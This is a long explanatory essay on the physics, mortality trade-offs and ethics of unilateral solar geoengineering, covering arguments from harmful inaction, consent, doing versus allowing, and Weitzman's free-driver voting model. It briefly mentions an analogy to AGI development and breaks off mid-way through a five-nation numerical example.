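# Acting alone on solar geoengineering when inaction also harms, and what follows for decisions about AGI

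## What is solar geoengineering, and who is harmed with it and without it?

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a little sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. Scientists mostly call it solar radiation modification. Nobody has done it at a scale that would change the climate. Proposals include brightening ocean clouds with sea salt and putting mirrors in space, but the method researchers have studied most is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft release sulphur or other particles about 20 kilometres up. SAI would mask part of the warming from greenhouse gases for as long as the flights continued, but it would leave the gases in the atmosphere.

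Poulin (2026) points out in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that a single country or company could deploy solar geoengineering alone, even though its effects would be global. Unilateral deployment here means large-scale use by one actor without the agreement of the others affected. Most objections to it appeal to a procedural norm, which is a rule about how to make a decision (such as "consult the people downwind") rather than about which decision is right (such as "never cool the planet by more than 1 °C").

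The same worry comes up about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Whoever builds it would impose risks on everyone else, and some people reply that holding back imposes risks on everyone too. The climate case comes first here because it is older and has numerical estimates.

### How SAI would cool the planet

The Earth already reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. *Solar Geoengineering*, a review of the field by Parson and Keith (2024), estimates that SAI would reflect roughly another 1%.

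In the usual design, aircraft carry sulphur dioxide gas into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Over about a month, the gas oxidises and combines with water to form an aerosol of tiny sulphuric acid droplets, which scatter some incoming sunlight back to space. Winds spread the droplets around the hemisphere within a few months. They mostly stay in the hemisphere where the aircraft released the gas, unless the release point is near the equator, and this strongly affects rainfall. The droplets sink out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft have to keep replenishing them.

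Releasing the aerosol at high altitude makes the scheme practical. Aerosol released at the ground lasts a few days, while at 20 km it lasts more than a year and a half, so Parson and Keith estimate that the same cooling takes about a hundredth as much material at that height. People already cool the planet unintentionally with low-altitude aerosol. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review of the evidence by Britain's science academy, the haze from burning fuel and vegetation offsets about a quarter of the warming from greenhouse gases.

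Volcanic eruptions can cool the planet in the same way as high-altitude geoengineering. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put an estimated 10 to 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and by the middle of 1992 the average global surface temperature had dropped by 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Poulin gives a slightly wider range of 0.2 to 0.6 °C. The droplets that formed from the gas then fell out of the stratosphere, and the cooling faded within a few years.

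The Royal Society estimates that keeping the planet 1 °C cooler would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly the amount released by the Pinatubo eruption. Steady injection would cool more per tonne than the eruption did, because the oceans respond slowly and a single eruption's effect fades before they have cooled much. But heavy injection makes bigger droplets, which reflect less light for their weight and fall faster, so each extra tonne adds less cooling.

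This also limits what researchers can learn from Pinatubo. Its single pulse of aerosol is good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but researchers can't infer much from it about the effects of decades of constant injection, so they depend on climate models for that.

The aerosol must be constantly renewed because it lasts only a year or two, while about a fifth of the carbon dioxide released today will still be in the air in a thousand years. An SAI programme would therefore have to continue until greenhouse gas levels came down, which could take many decades or even centuries, and nobody could know at the start how long it would last.

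### What happens without it

The decade from 2015 to 2024 was about 1.24 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. Current government policies would lead to peak warming of about 3.1 °C this century, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates the global risks as high or very high once warming passes 2.5 °C.

Heat kills people directly. *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (Harding, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) cites a projection that by the end of the century warming will add about 14 temperature-related deaths per 100,000 people each year if emissions are moderate, and 85 if they are high. In a world of ten billion people, that would be 1.4 million or 8.5 million additional deaths a year. The increases would be largest in the hottest and poorest regions.

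Tropical cyclones bring heavier rain and stronger winds in a warmer world, and higher seas carry their floods further inland. Warming over the next few decades could destabilise the great ice sheets, but the full rise in sea level would take centuries, so most of the people affected have not been born yet.

None of these people agreed to this. This report uses "harmful inaction" for situations like this one, in which not acting also leaves people exposed to serious harm they did not agree to. "Inaction" is a slightly unfair word, since a government that refuses to use SAI can still cut emissions, and the Royal Society holds that SAI could at best supplement such cuts. Some fear that the prospect of SAI would weaken those cuts. But even steep cuts would not remove the warming that has already happened or do much to limit warming over the next couple of decades, whereas SAI could lower temperatures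 within years.

### What SAI would do

Parson and Keith summarise simulations in which SAI offsets half or less of a moderate amount of warming and cools both hemispheres equally. In these simulations, extreme heat, extreme rainfall, droughts, floods, tropical storms and sea-level rise all lessen. Some places get worse, meaning that their climate moves further from its pre-industrial state, but these places cover less than 0.5% of the Earth's surface for temperature and rainfall, and less than 2% for water availability.

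Those figures depend on someone doing it carefully, mainly because of the effects on rain. Any SAI programme would reduce average global rainfall, and by more than the same amount of cooling from lower greenhouse gas levels would. A shift in the belt of heavy rain near the equator, which feeds the monsoons, is more worrying. The belt moves towards whichever hemisphere is warmer, so cooling only the north would push it south and leave the Sahel, the dry strip below the Sahara, with less rain. Volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere have a similar effect and are a leading cause of Sahel droughts. Cooling only the north would also reduce the number of storms in the North Atlantic, so Atlantic coasts could have fewer hurricanes while African farmers lost their harvest. Cooling only the south would bring the North Atlantic more storms.

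Around 60% of the world's people live in the monsoon lands of the northern hemisphere, so even small errors there can affect many people. In models, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) tends to weaken the monsoons, although in some runs with well-balanced injection the change over India is too small to distinguish from chance.

The Royal Society concludes from this that international governance would be essential to reduce such risks. That is probably right, but it does not follow from the physics alone. Even injection on both sides of the equator gives better results in the models, and a competent state acting alone could in principle do that. The case for international agreement must rest partly on a guess that lone actors would be more careless, or would choose the pattern of cooling that suits them.

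Ozone loss is a smaller concern. The droplets provide surfaces on which leftover industrial chemicals destroy ozone, and they heat the stratosphere, which alters its chemistry and winds. SAI might delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The damage from the industrial chemicals should shrink as they disappear.

SAI would also leave some climate harms in place. Carbon dioxide would keep dissolving in the oceans and making them more acidic, whatever the temperature. Poulin also lists sea-level rise and polar ice loss among the things SAI will not stop or reverse, while the Royal Society expects SAI to reduce sea-level rise. These claims are compatible because SAI could slow the rise without stopping it.

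The most dramatic danger comes from stopping. If a large programme ended suddenly and nobody restarted it, the droplets would be gone within a couple of years and would no longer offset the accumulated greenhouse gases. At least half of the masked warming would return within a decade, an effect called termination shock. Suddenly losing even 0.4 °C of masking would make the following decade warm faster than any in recent experience, and some ecosystems could collapse because they cannot adapt at that speed. A gap of a few months, or even a year, would probably do little harm, so a shock requires a lasting failure, such as a partner in the programme pulling out for good. A slow, planned phase-out would also avoid it, but whoever starts SAI at scale leaves later generations with a programme they cannot safely stop at short notice.

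It would also be hard to tell who had been hurt. The Royal Society reproduces four simulations of the temperature in Beijing with the same emissions and the same SAI programme starting in 2035, differing only in the natural variation of the weather. Over the first ten years of injection, one shows rapid warming, another shows warming continuing as before, the third levels off and the fourth cools. A Beijing resident in the first simulation would wrongly conclude that SAI had failed or made things worse. Effects on rainfall would be even harder to identify. Any scheme to compensate the people harmed by SAI would immediately have trouble working out who they were.

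SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2024), a review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission, reports that experts disagree sharply about how to apply model results to real conditions, since the simulations generally leave out the politics of deployment. Parson and Keith are more confident in the models because the field rests on decades of ordinary atmospheric science. But they imagine a policymaker who chose a design because research showed it would cut African droughts by 30%. The decision would still be sound if the true figure were 20% or 40%, but it would be a disaster if droughts actually rose by 30%. They write that they cannot confidently judge which kind of error the current research is more likely to contain.

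### Counting deaths on both sides

We can't tell from a list of harms whether using solar geoengineering would be worse than going without it. Harding and colleagues tried to compare some of these harms by counting deaths.

They ran a climate model under three sets of conditions: the climate of the 1990s, doubled carbon dioxide, and doubled carbon dioxide with the sun dimmed by 1.7% to represent SAI. The dimming offset 2.2 °C of the 2.5 °C warming. To estimate deaths, they used an existing statistical analysis of how death rates respond to hot and cold days, based on records from 40 countries. The response varies with people's age, their income and the climate they are used to. They applied this analysis to 24,378 regions, each about the size of an American county, using population and income levels projected for 2080 and assuming that people had adapted to whichever climate they lived in.

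For each 1 °C of cooling, annual deaths fell by about 4 per 100,000 people, or a little over 400,000. The 90% range runs from 1.2 million more deaths to 2.7 million fewer.

They compare this with an earlier estimate that the sulphur itself would cause about 26,000 deaths a year per 1 °C of cooling, through air pollution and through skin cancers from a thinner ozone layer. Adjusted for population, the benefit is around 13 times the harm. Four months earlier, Parson and Keith had estimated that the fall in heat-related deaths would be roughly 100 times the deaths from pollution and ultraviolet light. Keith is an author of both papers, and the drop from 100 to 13 gives some idea of how uncertain these ratios are.

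People usually quote the ratio of 13, but the probability that cooling would save lives on balance deserves equal attention. Harding and colleagues put it at just 61% once they allowed for the uncertainty in their estimates. Ignoring the sulphur's effects raised it only to 65%, so the main uncertainty is how many deaths from heat a cooler world would prevent and how many deaths from cold it would add.

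The estimate also depends on the assumptions. If people neither grow richer nor adapt to the heat, the benefit is about five times larger, at 21 deaths avoided per 100,000. In a second climate model, which explicitly simulated sulphur injection at four latitudes, the benefit in the 2050s was only 0.1 per 100,000. When the harm from sulphur was included, SAI in that model slightly raised the death rate in the 2040s and lowered it by 8 per 100,000 at the end of the century. The results differ partly because the second model's injection pattern avoided the extra cooling of the tropics that accounts for most of the lives saved in the first.

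The count leaves out crops, water, ecosystems, war and termination shock, and it is based on an evenly spread programme, which a careless actor might not run. Harding and colleagues warn that a favourable ratio cannot be enough to justify deployment. Careful SAI seems more likely than not to save lives from heat, perhaps a great many, but the opposite result would not be very surprising.

The totals also combine people who gain with people who lose. In the main model, the risk of death falls for 65% of the world's people and rises for 35%, or about four billion people in 2080. Each degree of cooling lowers annual deaths by 4 per 100,000 people in Delhi but raises them by 14 per 100,000 in Boston, where the additional deaths from cold outnumber the deaths avoided from heat. (The ranges for both cities include zero.) Most of the deaths avoided or added are among people over 65. Hot, poor regions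 generally gain and cold, rich ones lose, so by this measure SAI favours the people whom warming harms most. Changes in rainfall complicate this pattern, because a badly balanced programme would harm the Sahel, one of the hottest and poorest regions in the world.

Cooling the planet would kill some people and letting it warm will kill others, and neither group has consented. If people are harmed either way, does it still matter who decides, and how?

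## If nobody agreed to global warming, is permission needed to counter it?

Luke Iseman thinks people shouldn't need permission to try to fix runaway climate change. His startup, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, with one gram of the gas for each credit. He gave his reason in an interview with Stephen Robert Miller for *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, an article in *Noema* magazine: "Nobody asked me whether I wanted to have runaway climate change."

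His balloons are far too small to cool the planet measurably. But anyone with a fleet of suitable aircraft could use the same argument, and some people defend building AGI with a version of it.

### The argument from harmful inaction

Iseman's remark compresses several steps. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Warming exposes people to serious harm that they never agreed to.
2. Anyone who could cool the planet, and doesn't, leaves those people exposed.
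3. Cooling the planet would expose some people to serious harm that they never agreed to either.
4. So every option, including doing nothing, lacks the consent of the people it harms.
5. An objection that applies equally to every option can't rule out one of them.
6. So lack of consent can't, by itself, rule out cooling the planet.
7. So whoever is able to cool the planet may do so without asking anyone.

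Step 6 is the weak conclusion and step 7 is the strong one. The weak conclusion is close to right. Someone who rejects solar geoengineering because a farmer in the Sahel hasn't agreed to it has to explain why it doesn't matter that a labourer in Delhi hasn't agreed to the heat. A rule that requires everyone's consent would forbid every option, including doing nothing, so it can't help us choose between them.

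But the weak conclusion doesn't settle who should do the cooling, or how much. It applies equally to a programme run by the United Nations and one run by a billionaire. The strong conclusion requires a further premise, that the missing consent was the only thing wrong with acting alone. An unconscious patient, for example, can't consent to surgery or to going without it. That is a good reason not to let the lack of consent block the surgery, but it doesn't mean that just anyone may operate.

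Iseman may not fully believe the strong conclusion. He told Miller that he hoped people would oppose the privatisation of geoengineering, and that he could serve as a "bogeyman" who frightens governments into taking over. That sounds more like civil disobedience than a claim that he has a right to geoengineer. In *Who May Geoengineer*, the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith (2021) rejects civil disobedience as a justification for large-scale SAI. The people who sat in at segregated lunch counters in Nashville violated the owners' unjust legal right to segregate, whereas SAI that disrupted rainfall would violate people's legitimate claims to food and water. This objection doesn't apply to a handful of balloons, but only because they don't affect the climate.

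### Why wait?

The best case for urgency concerns the poor. Horton (2015), in *One Good Reason Why the Left Should Give Geoengineering a Second Look*, points out that they have the least protection against heatwaves, drought and floods, and that many live in the tropics, where these harms will concentrate. Adaptation has limits, since maize, rice and wheat won't grow above certain temperatures. Emission cuts work slowly, so Horton concludes that solar geoengineering is the only policy that looks able to reduce the harm soon, and he accuses left-wing opponents of research of betraying their own concern for social justice.

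He also thinks that fears about the monsoons came partly from the way scientists ran their early simulations. They modelled very large interventions so that the effects would stand out clearly from the noise, and this exaggerated the side effects as well. More realistic runs showed every region ending up closer to its pre-industrial climate. (That is a little rosier than the later simulations that Parson and Keith describe, in which a small share of the land does worse.)

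Horton and the physicist David Keith have used the same concern for the poor to defend research. Marion Hourdequin's reply to them, *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*, reports their view that such research is justified because everyone, and especially the global poor, could benefit from the knowledge. Estimates of the deaths that cooling could prevent give this view some force. If the central estimate of Harding and colleagues is right, going without 1 °C of cooling would lead to more than 400,000 additional deaths a year in the world they model for 2080. Anyone who argues for another decade of talks has to account for the deaths that delay could cause.

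Still, Horton and Keith are defending research, and that does not establish a right to deploy. Hourdequin objects that even for research they consider only who gains and who loses, not who takes part in the decision and whose views are heard. There is also something suspicious about rich countries invoking the poor here. Smith (2016), in a blog post also called *Who May Geoengineer*, says they would be offering to remove a threat they had created, by a method convenient for them and risky for everyone else.

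### Causing harm and letting it happen

Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. The doctrine of doing and allowing, as philosophers call it, holds that causing a harm takes more justification than letting an equal harm happen. If the doctrine is correct, step 5 doesn't apply, because the lack of consent counts more heavily against SAI than against leaving the planet to warm. Morrow (2014), in *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire*, applied it to solar geoengineering, along with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harms people foresee but don't intend are easier to justify than harms they intend. He concluded that the argument for using solar geoengineering to reduce climate risks is weaker than it appears.

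Hardly anyone with the means to cool the planet is a bystander to global warming. A country that has burned coal for two centuries helped cause it, and if that country "does nothing", it continues to emit and so causes more harm. Oddly, the doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it then weighs most heavily against action by a small island state that has emitted almost nothing, because only such a state would merely be allowing harm if it did nothing.

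Smith (2014), in *Redirecting Threats*, thinks SAI needs a strong justification however we classify emissions, because it redirects a threat from some people to others. His 2016 post illustrates this with two stories. In one, an assassin attacks you in your flat, and you shoot at him, miss, and kill a neighbour through the wall. In the other, you see the assassin coming and change the number on your door, so that he kills your neighbour instead. The second is much harder to defend, even though the neighbour dies both times. Smith thinks SAI is more like changing the number, because the same cooling that protects one group disrupts another group's rain.

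One could reply that most people approve of redirecting a threat in the trolley problem, where a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Smith answers that the bystander has nothing at stake, whereas a threatened state that used SAI would be more like someone on the track who diverts the trolley onto others to save himself.

It isn't clear that SAI redirects anything in this sense. Changing the door number protects you by sending the killer to somebody else, but SAI would protect an island just as well if nobody's rains failed. The drought would be a by-product, like the stray bullet. Smith concedes he could be wrong about this.

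Whether cooling injures someone also depends on what we compare the outcome with. In the model Harding and colleagues used, cooling adds deaths from cold in Boston because it returns the city to roughly the winters it had in the 1990s. That is an injury only if Bostonians have a right to keep the warmth that other people's emissions gave them. A farmer in the Sahel has a much clearer complaint if SAI makes the rains fail when they wouldn't have failed in either the old climate or the warmed one.

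So the distinction makes SAI harder to justify, especially where it would create new harms instead of undoing old changes. But this is true whoever carries it out. A programme that every government had approved would cause the same droughts as a lone state flying the same aircraft, so the case against acting alone needs a further argument.

### Taking the decision away from others

The planet's current temperature is a side effect of billions of people burning fuel for other reasons, and none of them chose it or could have set it alone. Someone who ran SAI at scale would be setting the temperature for everyone, year after year. Besides exposing other people to risk, they would be taking over a decision that those people have just as good a claim to make.

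Smith (2021) gives a reason to care about this even if the decision is a good one. He says one party dominates another when it has superior power over them and doesn't have to answer to them for how it uses that power. A dictator who always governs well still dominates people, because the dictator alone decides whether to go on governing well. In *Geoengineering Justice*, Hourdequin (2018) says solar geoengineering could reduce climate injustice, but could also make it worse if a few people keep control of the research and the plans for deployment.

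The counter-reply, which Smith accepts, is that others have already taken this decision away from most of the world. High-emitting countries are richer and less exposed to warming, and no climate deal can work without them, so they can hold out for terms that suit them. Low-emitting countries have almost nothing to bargain with. Smith imagines a fairly wealthy low-emitting island nation, Oceania, which will disappear under the sea unless it uses SAI. He doesn't think Oceania could claim self-defence, because some of the emissions that threaten it come from people escaping dire poverty. Those people are arguably entitled to emit, and the side effects of SAI would fall mainly on them.

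He does think Oceania could be justified in a kind of revolution. If it controlled the cooling, it could threaten to stop, and since no country could cope well with termination shock, the big emitters would have to cut. But Smith attaches strict conditions. Oceania must aim openly at changing the unjust relations between states, and not just at saving itself. It must bring the people it is likely to hurt into the decision, and give up some of its own interests for their sake. It must also succeed, because good intentions and good odds won't make up for violating people's rights if the revolution fails. The second condition leads Smith to say that Oceania "will not be able to act unilaterally". This is about the most sympathetic lone actor anyone could invent, and even it turns out to need a coalition. (The plan also means holding termination shock over the coalition's own members, which seems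 a strange way to show them respect.)

Floyd (2023), in *Solar Geoengineering: The View from Just War/Securitization Theories*, takes a much more permissive view. She adapts the ethics of war to emergency measures against threats that nobody intends, and she doesn't require consent for them. She argues that any good reason to object to a rescue will be that the threat isn't serious enough, or that the rescue would do too much harm or probably wouldn't work. Her criteria already include all of these, so she thinks a refusal adds no further reason against acting. She accepts that an actor could even have a duty to use solar geoengineering against the wishes of the people it was trying to save, and she acknowledges that some readers will find this repugnant.

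Floyd and Smith disagree about whether it matters who makes a decision that we know is right. Even if Floyd is correct that it doesn't, an actor still has to find out whether the decision is right, and people who refuse a rescue often know something the rescuer doesn't. The Saami, for instance, oppose geoengineering even though warming is damaging the snow their reindeer herding depends on. A government that wanted to help them would learn more by asking why they object than by checking its plan against a list of conditions.

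None of this gives each person a veto. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) argues that opting out of a collective decision isn't a fundamental democratic right, and that seems correct. People who lose a vote have to live with the result, but they did get to vote, and a lone actor would deny them that. How many people or states would have to agree is a separate and harder problem.

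### Asking first

People who want to cool the planet can usually ask for permission first, but Iseman's reasoning makes it look as if the only options are to let the planet warm or to cool it without permission. If the complaint about warming is that nobody consulted the people it hurts, it is odd to respond by cooling the planet without consulting them either.

Supporters of acting alone answer that asking for permission won't work. In an outline for a later paper, *Who May Geoengineer II*, Smith says that a legitimate global system for deciding about solar geoengineering would be ideal but is unlikely to develop. Floyd cites a study of governments' responses to a draft resolution on geoengineering at the 2019 UN Environment Assembly. The governments disagreed about their goals and even about what counted as knowledge, and the study found little reason to expect comprehensive global rules.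 Miller says that a world capable of such agreement probably wouldn't be in its present trouble.

That last point is good but not decisive. Cutting emissions means rebuilding every country's energy supply. Cooling the planet takes far less collective effort, so states might find it easier to agree on, although they would still argue about how much cooling to have and where. Warming also builds up over decades and SAI works quickly, so states could negotiate for a few years and still have the option of using it. There are also ways of asking that fall between a treaty everyone signs and no consultation at all. A state that couldn't get the whole world to agree could still put its plan to the countries most likely to lose their rain.

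The difficulty of reaching agreement is therefore a reason to start negotiating early. It becomes a reason to go ahead without agreement only after a serious attempt to reach one has failed.

### Would the prospect of cooling make the warming worse?

Step 2 of the argument leaves out the effect that a potential rescuer may have on warming. If governments expect cheap cooling to be available later, they may cut emissions less now. This effect is called mitigation deterrence ("mitigation" means cutting emissions). If it is strong, people who offer to counter warming also contribute to it.

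There are decent reasons to expect some deterrence. Miller writes that the fossil fuel industry has admitted investing in geoengineering schemes in the hope of continuing business as usual. The money for solar geoengineering now comes from elsewhere. Kevin Surprise, an environmental studies lecturer at Mount Holyoke College, told Miller that the core funders include at least 11 billionaires or foundations set up by billionaires, mostly from technology and finance. He thinks they want a fallback in case the market-led switch to clean energy goes too slowly. Research can also gain its own momentum, because it creates institutions whose job is to promote what they study.

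The evidence against is more direct, though not very strong. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil*, reports that global emissions rose by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005. Geoengineering was a fringe idea throughout that period, so governments evidently didn't need it as an excuse for not cutting emissions. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, cites a survey experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who had read about geoengineering were slightly more worried about climate change than people who hadn't. This may be because people tend to doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed solutions, so a solution other than regulation makes the problem easier to accept.

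Freiman also cites modelling work in which the threat of a reckless lone actor makes other countries cut emissions more. A country that doesn't fear warming much might still cut emissions to keep a neighbour from getting desperate enough to act alone. He thinks it is too early to say whether this would happen.

Gernot Wagner observes in *Geoengineering: The Gamble* that people usually make this kind of objection only to policies they already dislike, as when opponents of birth control warn that it encourages unsafe sex. This is a fair criticism of the people who object, but they could still be right about a policy's effects.

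It is hard to conclude much from this evidence, because a survey of how worried people are is a poor guide to what finance ministries will do, and the modelling shows only what calculating governments might do. Clark (2023) argues that both sides in the debate over research often make inaccurate or inconsistent assumptions about political actors. Someone might assume, for example, that governments are too short-sighted to cut emissions but disciplined enough to run SAI carefully for a century.

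Mitigation deterrence is a weak objection to acting alone in particular, because a respectable international programme would probably do more than a rogue operator to reassure a government that wanted to cut emissions slowly.

### Arming the future

The longest-running dispute about harmful inaction concerns the idea of a "lesser evil". In 2006 the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen argued that cutting emissions was by far the best response to climate change, but that hoping for it had become "a pious wish", and that scientists should study SAI in case it was needed. Gardiner calls this reasoning the "arm the future" argument. On this view, if emissions don't fall, people later this century may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, which would also be bad but less so. They could choose geoengineering only if someone had already done the research, so research should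 start now.

One of Gardiner's objections is that foreseeing an emergency is different from being in one. If a child is drowning in a pond, you pull the child out without asking how it happened, but if you only expect that a child will fall in one day, you can build a wall. Likewise, people who foresee a climate emergency could put huge sums into cheap clean energy, stockpile solar panels or set up a programme for refugees. The argument for geoengineering doesn't compare it with any of these options.

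He also asks who "we" are. The people who would do the research are the ones failing to cut emissions, and the people who would face the terrible choice are mostly their descendants. If I put you in danger through my own fault, I owe you more than a risky way out. Gardiner suggests that the present generation might owe its successors an enormous compensation fund, and might even have to take on the risks of geoengineering to spare them the catastrophe. Although Gardiner is a critic of geoengineering, this argument could support doing it sooner.

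Gardiner's most unusual objection is about what he calls "marring evils". In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis force a mother to choose which of her two children will live, or else lose both. She saves one, which may well be the best thing she could have done, but the choice ruins her life. Gardiner thinks that choosing to geoengineer could be a bit like this. It could be right in the circumstances and still permanently stain the people who do it, because their actions will make innocent people suffer. If so, forcing later generations into the choice is an especially serious wrong.

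Freiman deliberately limits his answer to the case where we have to choose between a catastrophe and the less harmful option of geoengineering. In that case, he argues, we ought to geoengineer. He rejects the suggestion that decent people should refuse even to consider it, because we can't know what harm refusing would do unless we consider it. Nor does he think that everyone who prepares for geoengineering shares in the moral failure, since some of them may have campaigned for emission cuts and want a backup in case they lose. He also quotes the environmental philosopher Christopher Preston, whose *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (2011) had examined the case for setting aside a strong presumption against geoengineering. Preston says that if there is a moral stain, our emissions have already left it, and that geoengineering might be a serious attempt to make amends.

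Freiman seems right about the final moment, because it would be grotesque to let people die of heat to keep one's own record clean. But Gardiner's better objections are about what comes before that moment, and Freiman's conditional argument doesn't answer them. They also bear on Iseman, who told Miller that he was "acting in an emergency". Gardiner warns that claims of emergency deserve suspicion because they are so useful to people who want an exemption from the normal rules.

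The same goes for a popular variation in which desperate countries such as the Maldives do the geoengineering themselves or beg others to do it, and it seems hard to justify refusing them. Gardiner replies in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* that this scenario doesn't clearly justify pursuing geoengineering and may even count against it. If richer countries can see that they are driving people to desperation, they should first stop doing so.

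### When acting alone could be justified

In some emergencies, nobody expects you to ask permission. Freiman mentions the philosopher Eric Mack's example of a hiker who will freeze to death unless he breaks into an empty cabin. The hiker may break in, but he has to compensate the owner afterwards. If acting alone on the climate were like that, the strong conclusion would be true.

The hiker's action is justified because he will die soon without shelter, can't reach the owner, has nowhere else to go, and does damage that is trivial next to a human life and easy to pay for. Smith thinks SAI doesn't meet the condition about damage, because bystanders could lose food, water and perhaps their lives, the same things the rescuer is trying to protect. He finds a closer comparison in *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the English case about two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a sick cabin boy to stay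 alive. Compensating people would also be difficult, because it is hard to tell whom SAI has hurt.

Proposed conditions for using solar geoengineering differ on how severe the threat must be. Floyd describes two earlier proposals based on the ethics of war. Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl would allow a state to act without international agreement only if climate change were about to make its territory uninhabitable or submerge it. Elizabeth Chalecki and Lisa Ferrari would let each state decide what counts as a grave enough threat, but would also require approval from the UN Security Council, so the state wouldn't really be acting alone.

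Floyd's own theory comes closest to the strong conclusion. She would allow a dictatorship or even a private group to act, provided that:

- the threat would destroy the essential character of something that people's basic needs depend on, such as a society or an ecosystem
- the actor sincerely intends to protect it
- the expected good outweighs the expected harm
- geoengineering is more likely to work than any less harmful alternative.

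These conditions are stricter than they look. Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives have about 1.6 million people between them, and India has about 1.3 billion in the figures Floyd uses. She thinks even fairly minor harm to India might outweigh the loss of all four countries. Floyd also says a global agreement would be better than acting alone.

Her list should probably also require that the actor has tried in good faith to reach a decision with others and found no way to do so. Otherwise, a state could skip asking whenever it expected others to refuse. This requirement would also mean that nobody could use the strong conclusion today, because hardly anyone has tried.

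Even with the longer list, the lone actor judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Harding and colleagues estimate a 61% chance that cooling would save lives on balance. Under Floyd's rules, a government that considers those odds good could go ahead, even if another government considers them little better than even.

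## Why does the actor who wants the most cooling decide for everyone?

Suppose several countries can cool the planet, and each decides for itself how much cooling to do. The country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone, because it can keep adding aerosol until it is satisfied. One country's aerosol adds to another's, and a country that wants less has no easy way to remove it from the stratosphere.

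Economists call that country the free driver. The name plays on "free rider", a term for someone who benefits from something others pay for.

### Free riders and free drivers

Countries can free ride on each other's emission cuts. A country that closes its coal plants pays the full cost but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, which is spread across the whole world. Every country therefore has a reason to cut too little and hope that others cut more.

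Solar geoengineering reverses this because it is so cheap. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) estimates that cutting emissions costs around $1 trillion a year, while a full-scale SAI programme would cost $10 to 20 billion a year and an early one only a few billion. The SAI figures cover delivering the particles but not the cooling's effects on other people's rainfall. A country that doesn't expect to suffer the side effects can treat SAI as a bargain.

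Cutting emissions is hard because enough countries have to act, while preventing unilateral cooling is hard because every country has to hold back. In *Playing God*, Wagner and Weitzman (2012) describe this second task as having to "coordinate international inaction". They think one terrible storm or flood could push a frightened government into starting geoengineering, even if nobody could prove that global warming had caused the disaster.

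The low cost of solar geoengineering matters mainly because countries may want different temperatures. A hot country may want a lot of cooling and a cold one none, but they share one atmosphere.

### Weitzman's model

The economist Martin Weitzman turned this into a small mathematical model in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). He uses the word "gob" for something that can be good or bad, depending on who gets it and how much they get. His main example is geoengineering.

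Each nation i has a preferred level of cooling, xᵢ. Everyone gets the same actual level, y. The further y is from what a nation wants, the worse off its citizens are:

- If there is too much cooling (y ≥ xᵢ), each citizen loses λ(y − xᵢ).
- If there is too little (y < xᵢ), each citizen loses (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y).

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how bad too much cooling is compared with too little. At λ = 1/2 they are equally bad. At λ = 3/4, a degree too much is three times as bad as a degree too little. Weitzman thinks λ is probably above one half. He suggests that overdoing geoengineering is more like convicting an innocent person, which is horrifying, than acquitting a guilty one, which is disturbing. He adds that too little cooling could be the worse error in some scenarios.

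In the model, cooling costs nothing and nobody can undo it. Any nation that has less cooling than it wants adds more, so the total rises to the largest xᵢ, the amount wanted by the nation that wants the most. That total is the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no nation could do better by changing its own choice alone.

To find the best level, Weitzman adds up everyone's losses and looks for the smallest total. Imagine raising the cooling very slightly from some level y. Let F(y) be the share of the world's people who want y or less. Each of them loses at the rate λ. The others, a share of 1 − F(y), still want more, and each of them gains at the rate 1 − λ. The gains outweigh the losses as long as F(y) is below 1 − λ. So cooling should rise until the share of people who have had enough reaches 1 − λ, and then stop. Because whole nations reach that point at once, F goes up in jumps,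 and the exact condition for the best level y∗ is

F₋(y∗) ≤ 1 − λ ≤ F(y∗)

where F₋(y∗) is the share of people who want strictly less than y∗. With λ at 3/4, cooling should stop once a quarter of the world's people have had enough. A free driver carries on until everybody has.

Weitzman's main result is that voters can find the best level without anyone doing this calculation. Suppose raising the cooling takes a share λ of the votes and lowering it takes a share 1 − λ. He proves that a level is best exactly when no other level can defeat it under this rule. Take λ = 3/4 again. At the best level, at least a quarter of voters want that much cooling or less, so at most three quarters could favour more, and a higher level can at most tie. At most a quarter want less, so a lower level can also at most tie.

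The uneven thresholds are needed because a vote records which way a person wants to move but not how much the move matters to them. If extra cooling hurts the people who don't want it three times as much as it helps the people who do, it should take three supporters to outweigh one opponent. When too much cooling and too little are equally bad, the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote, which settles on what the median voter wants.

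The rule also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. A nation that wants 2 °C of cooling but claims to want 5 °C still casts the same vote for "more". If the world averaged everyone's stated wishes instead, a nation could pull the result closer to what it wants by exaggerating.

### An example with five nations

Imagine five nations with equal populations that want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 °C of cooling, and let λ be 3/4.

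If the free driver decides, everyone gets 2 °C of cooling. The other four nations get 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1 °C more than they want, which is 6.3 °C in total. Multiplying this by 3/4 and dividing by the five nations gives an average loss of 0.945.

If any nation can veto cooling, the one that wants none will block it. The other four then get a total of 3.7 °C less cooling than they want, and the average loss is 0.185.

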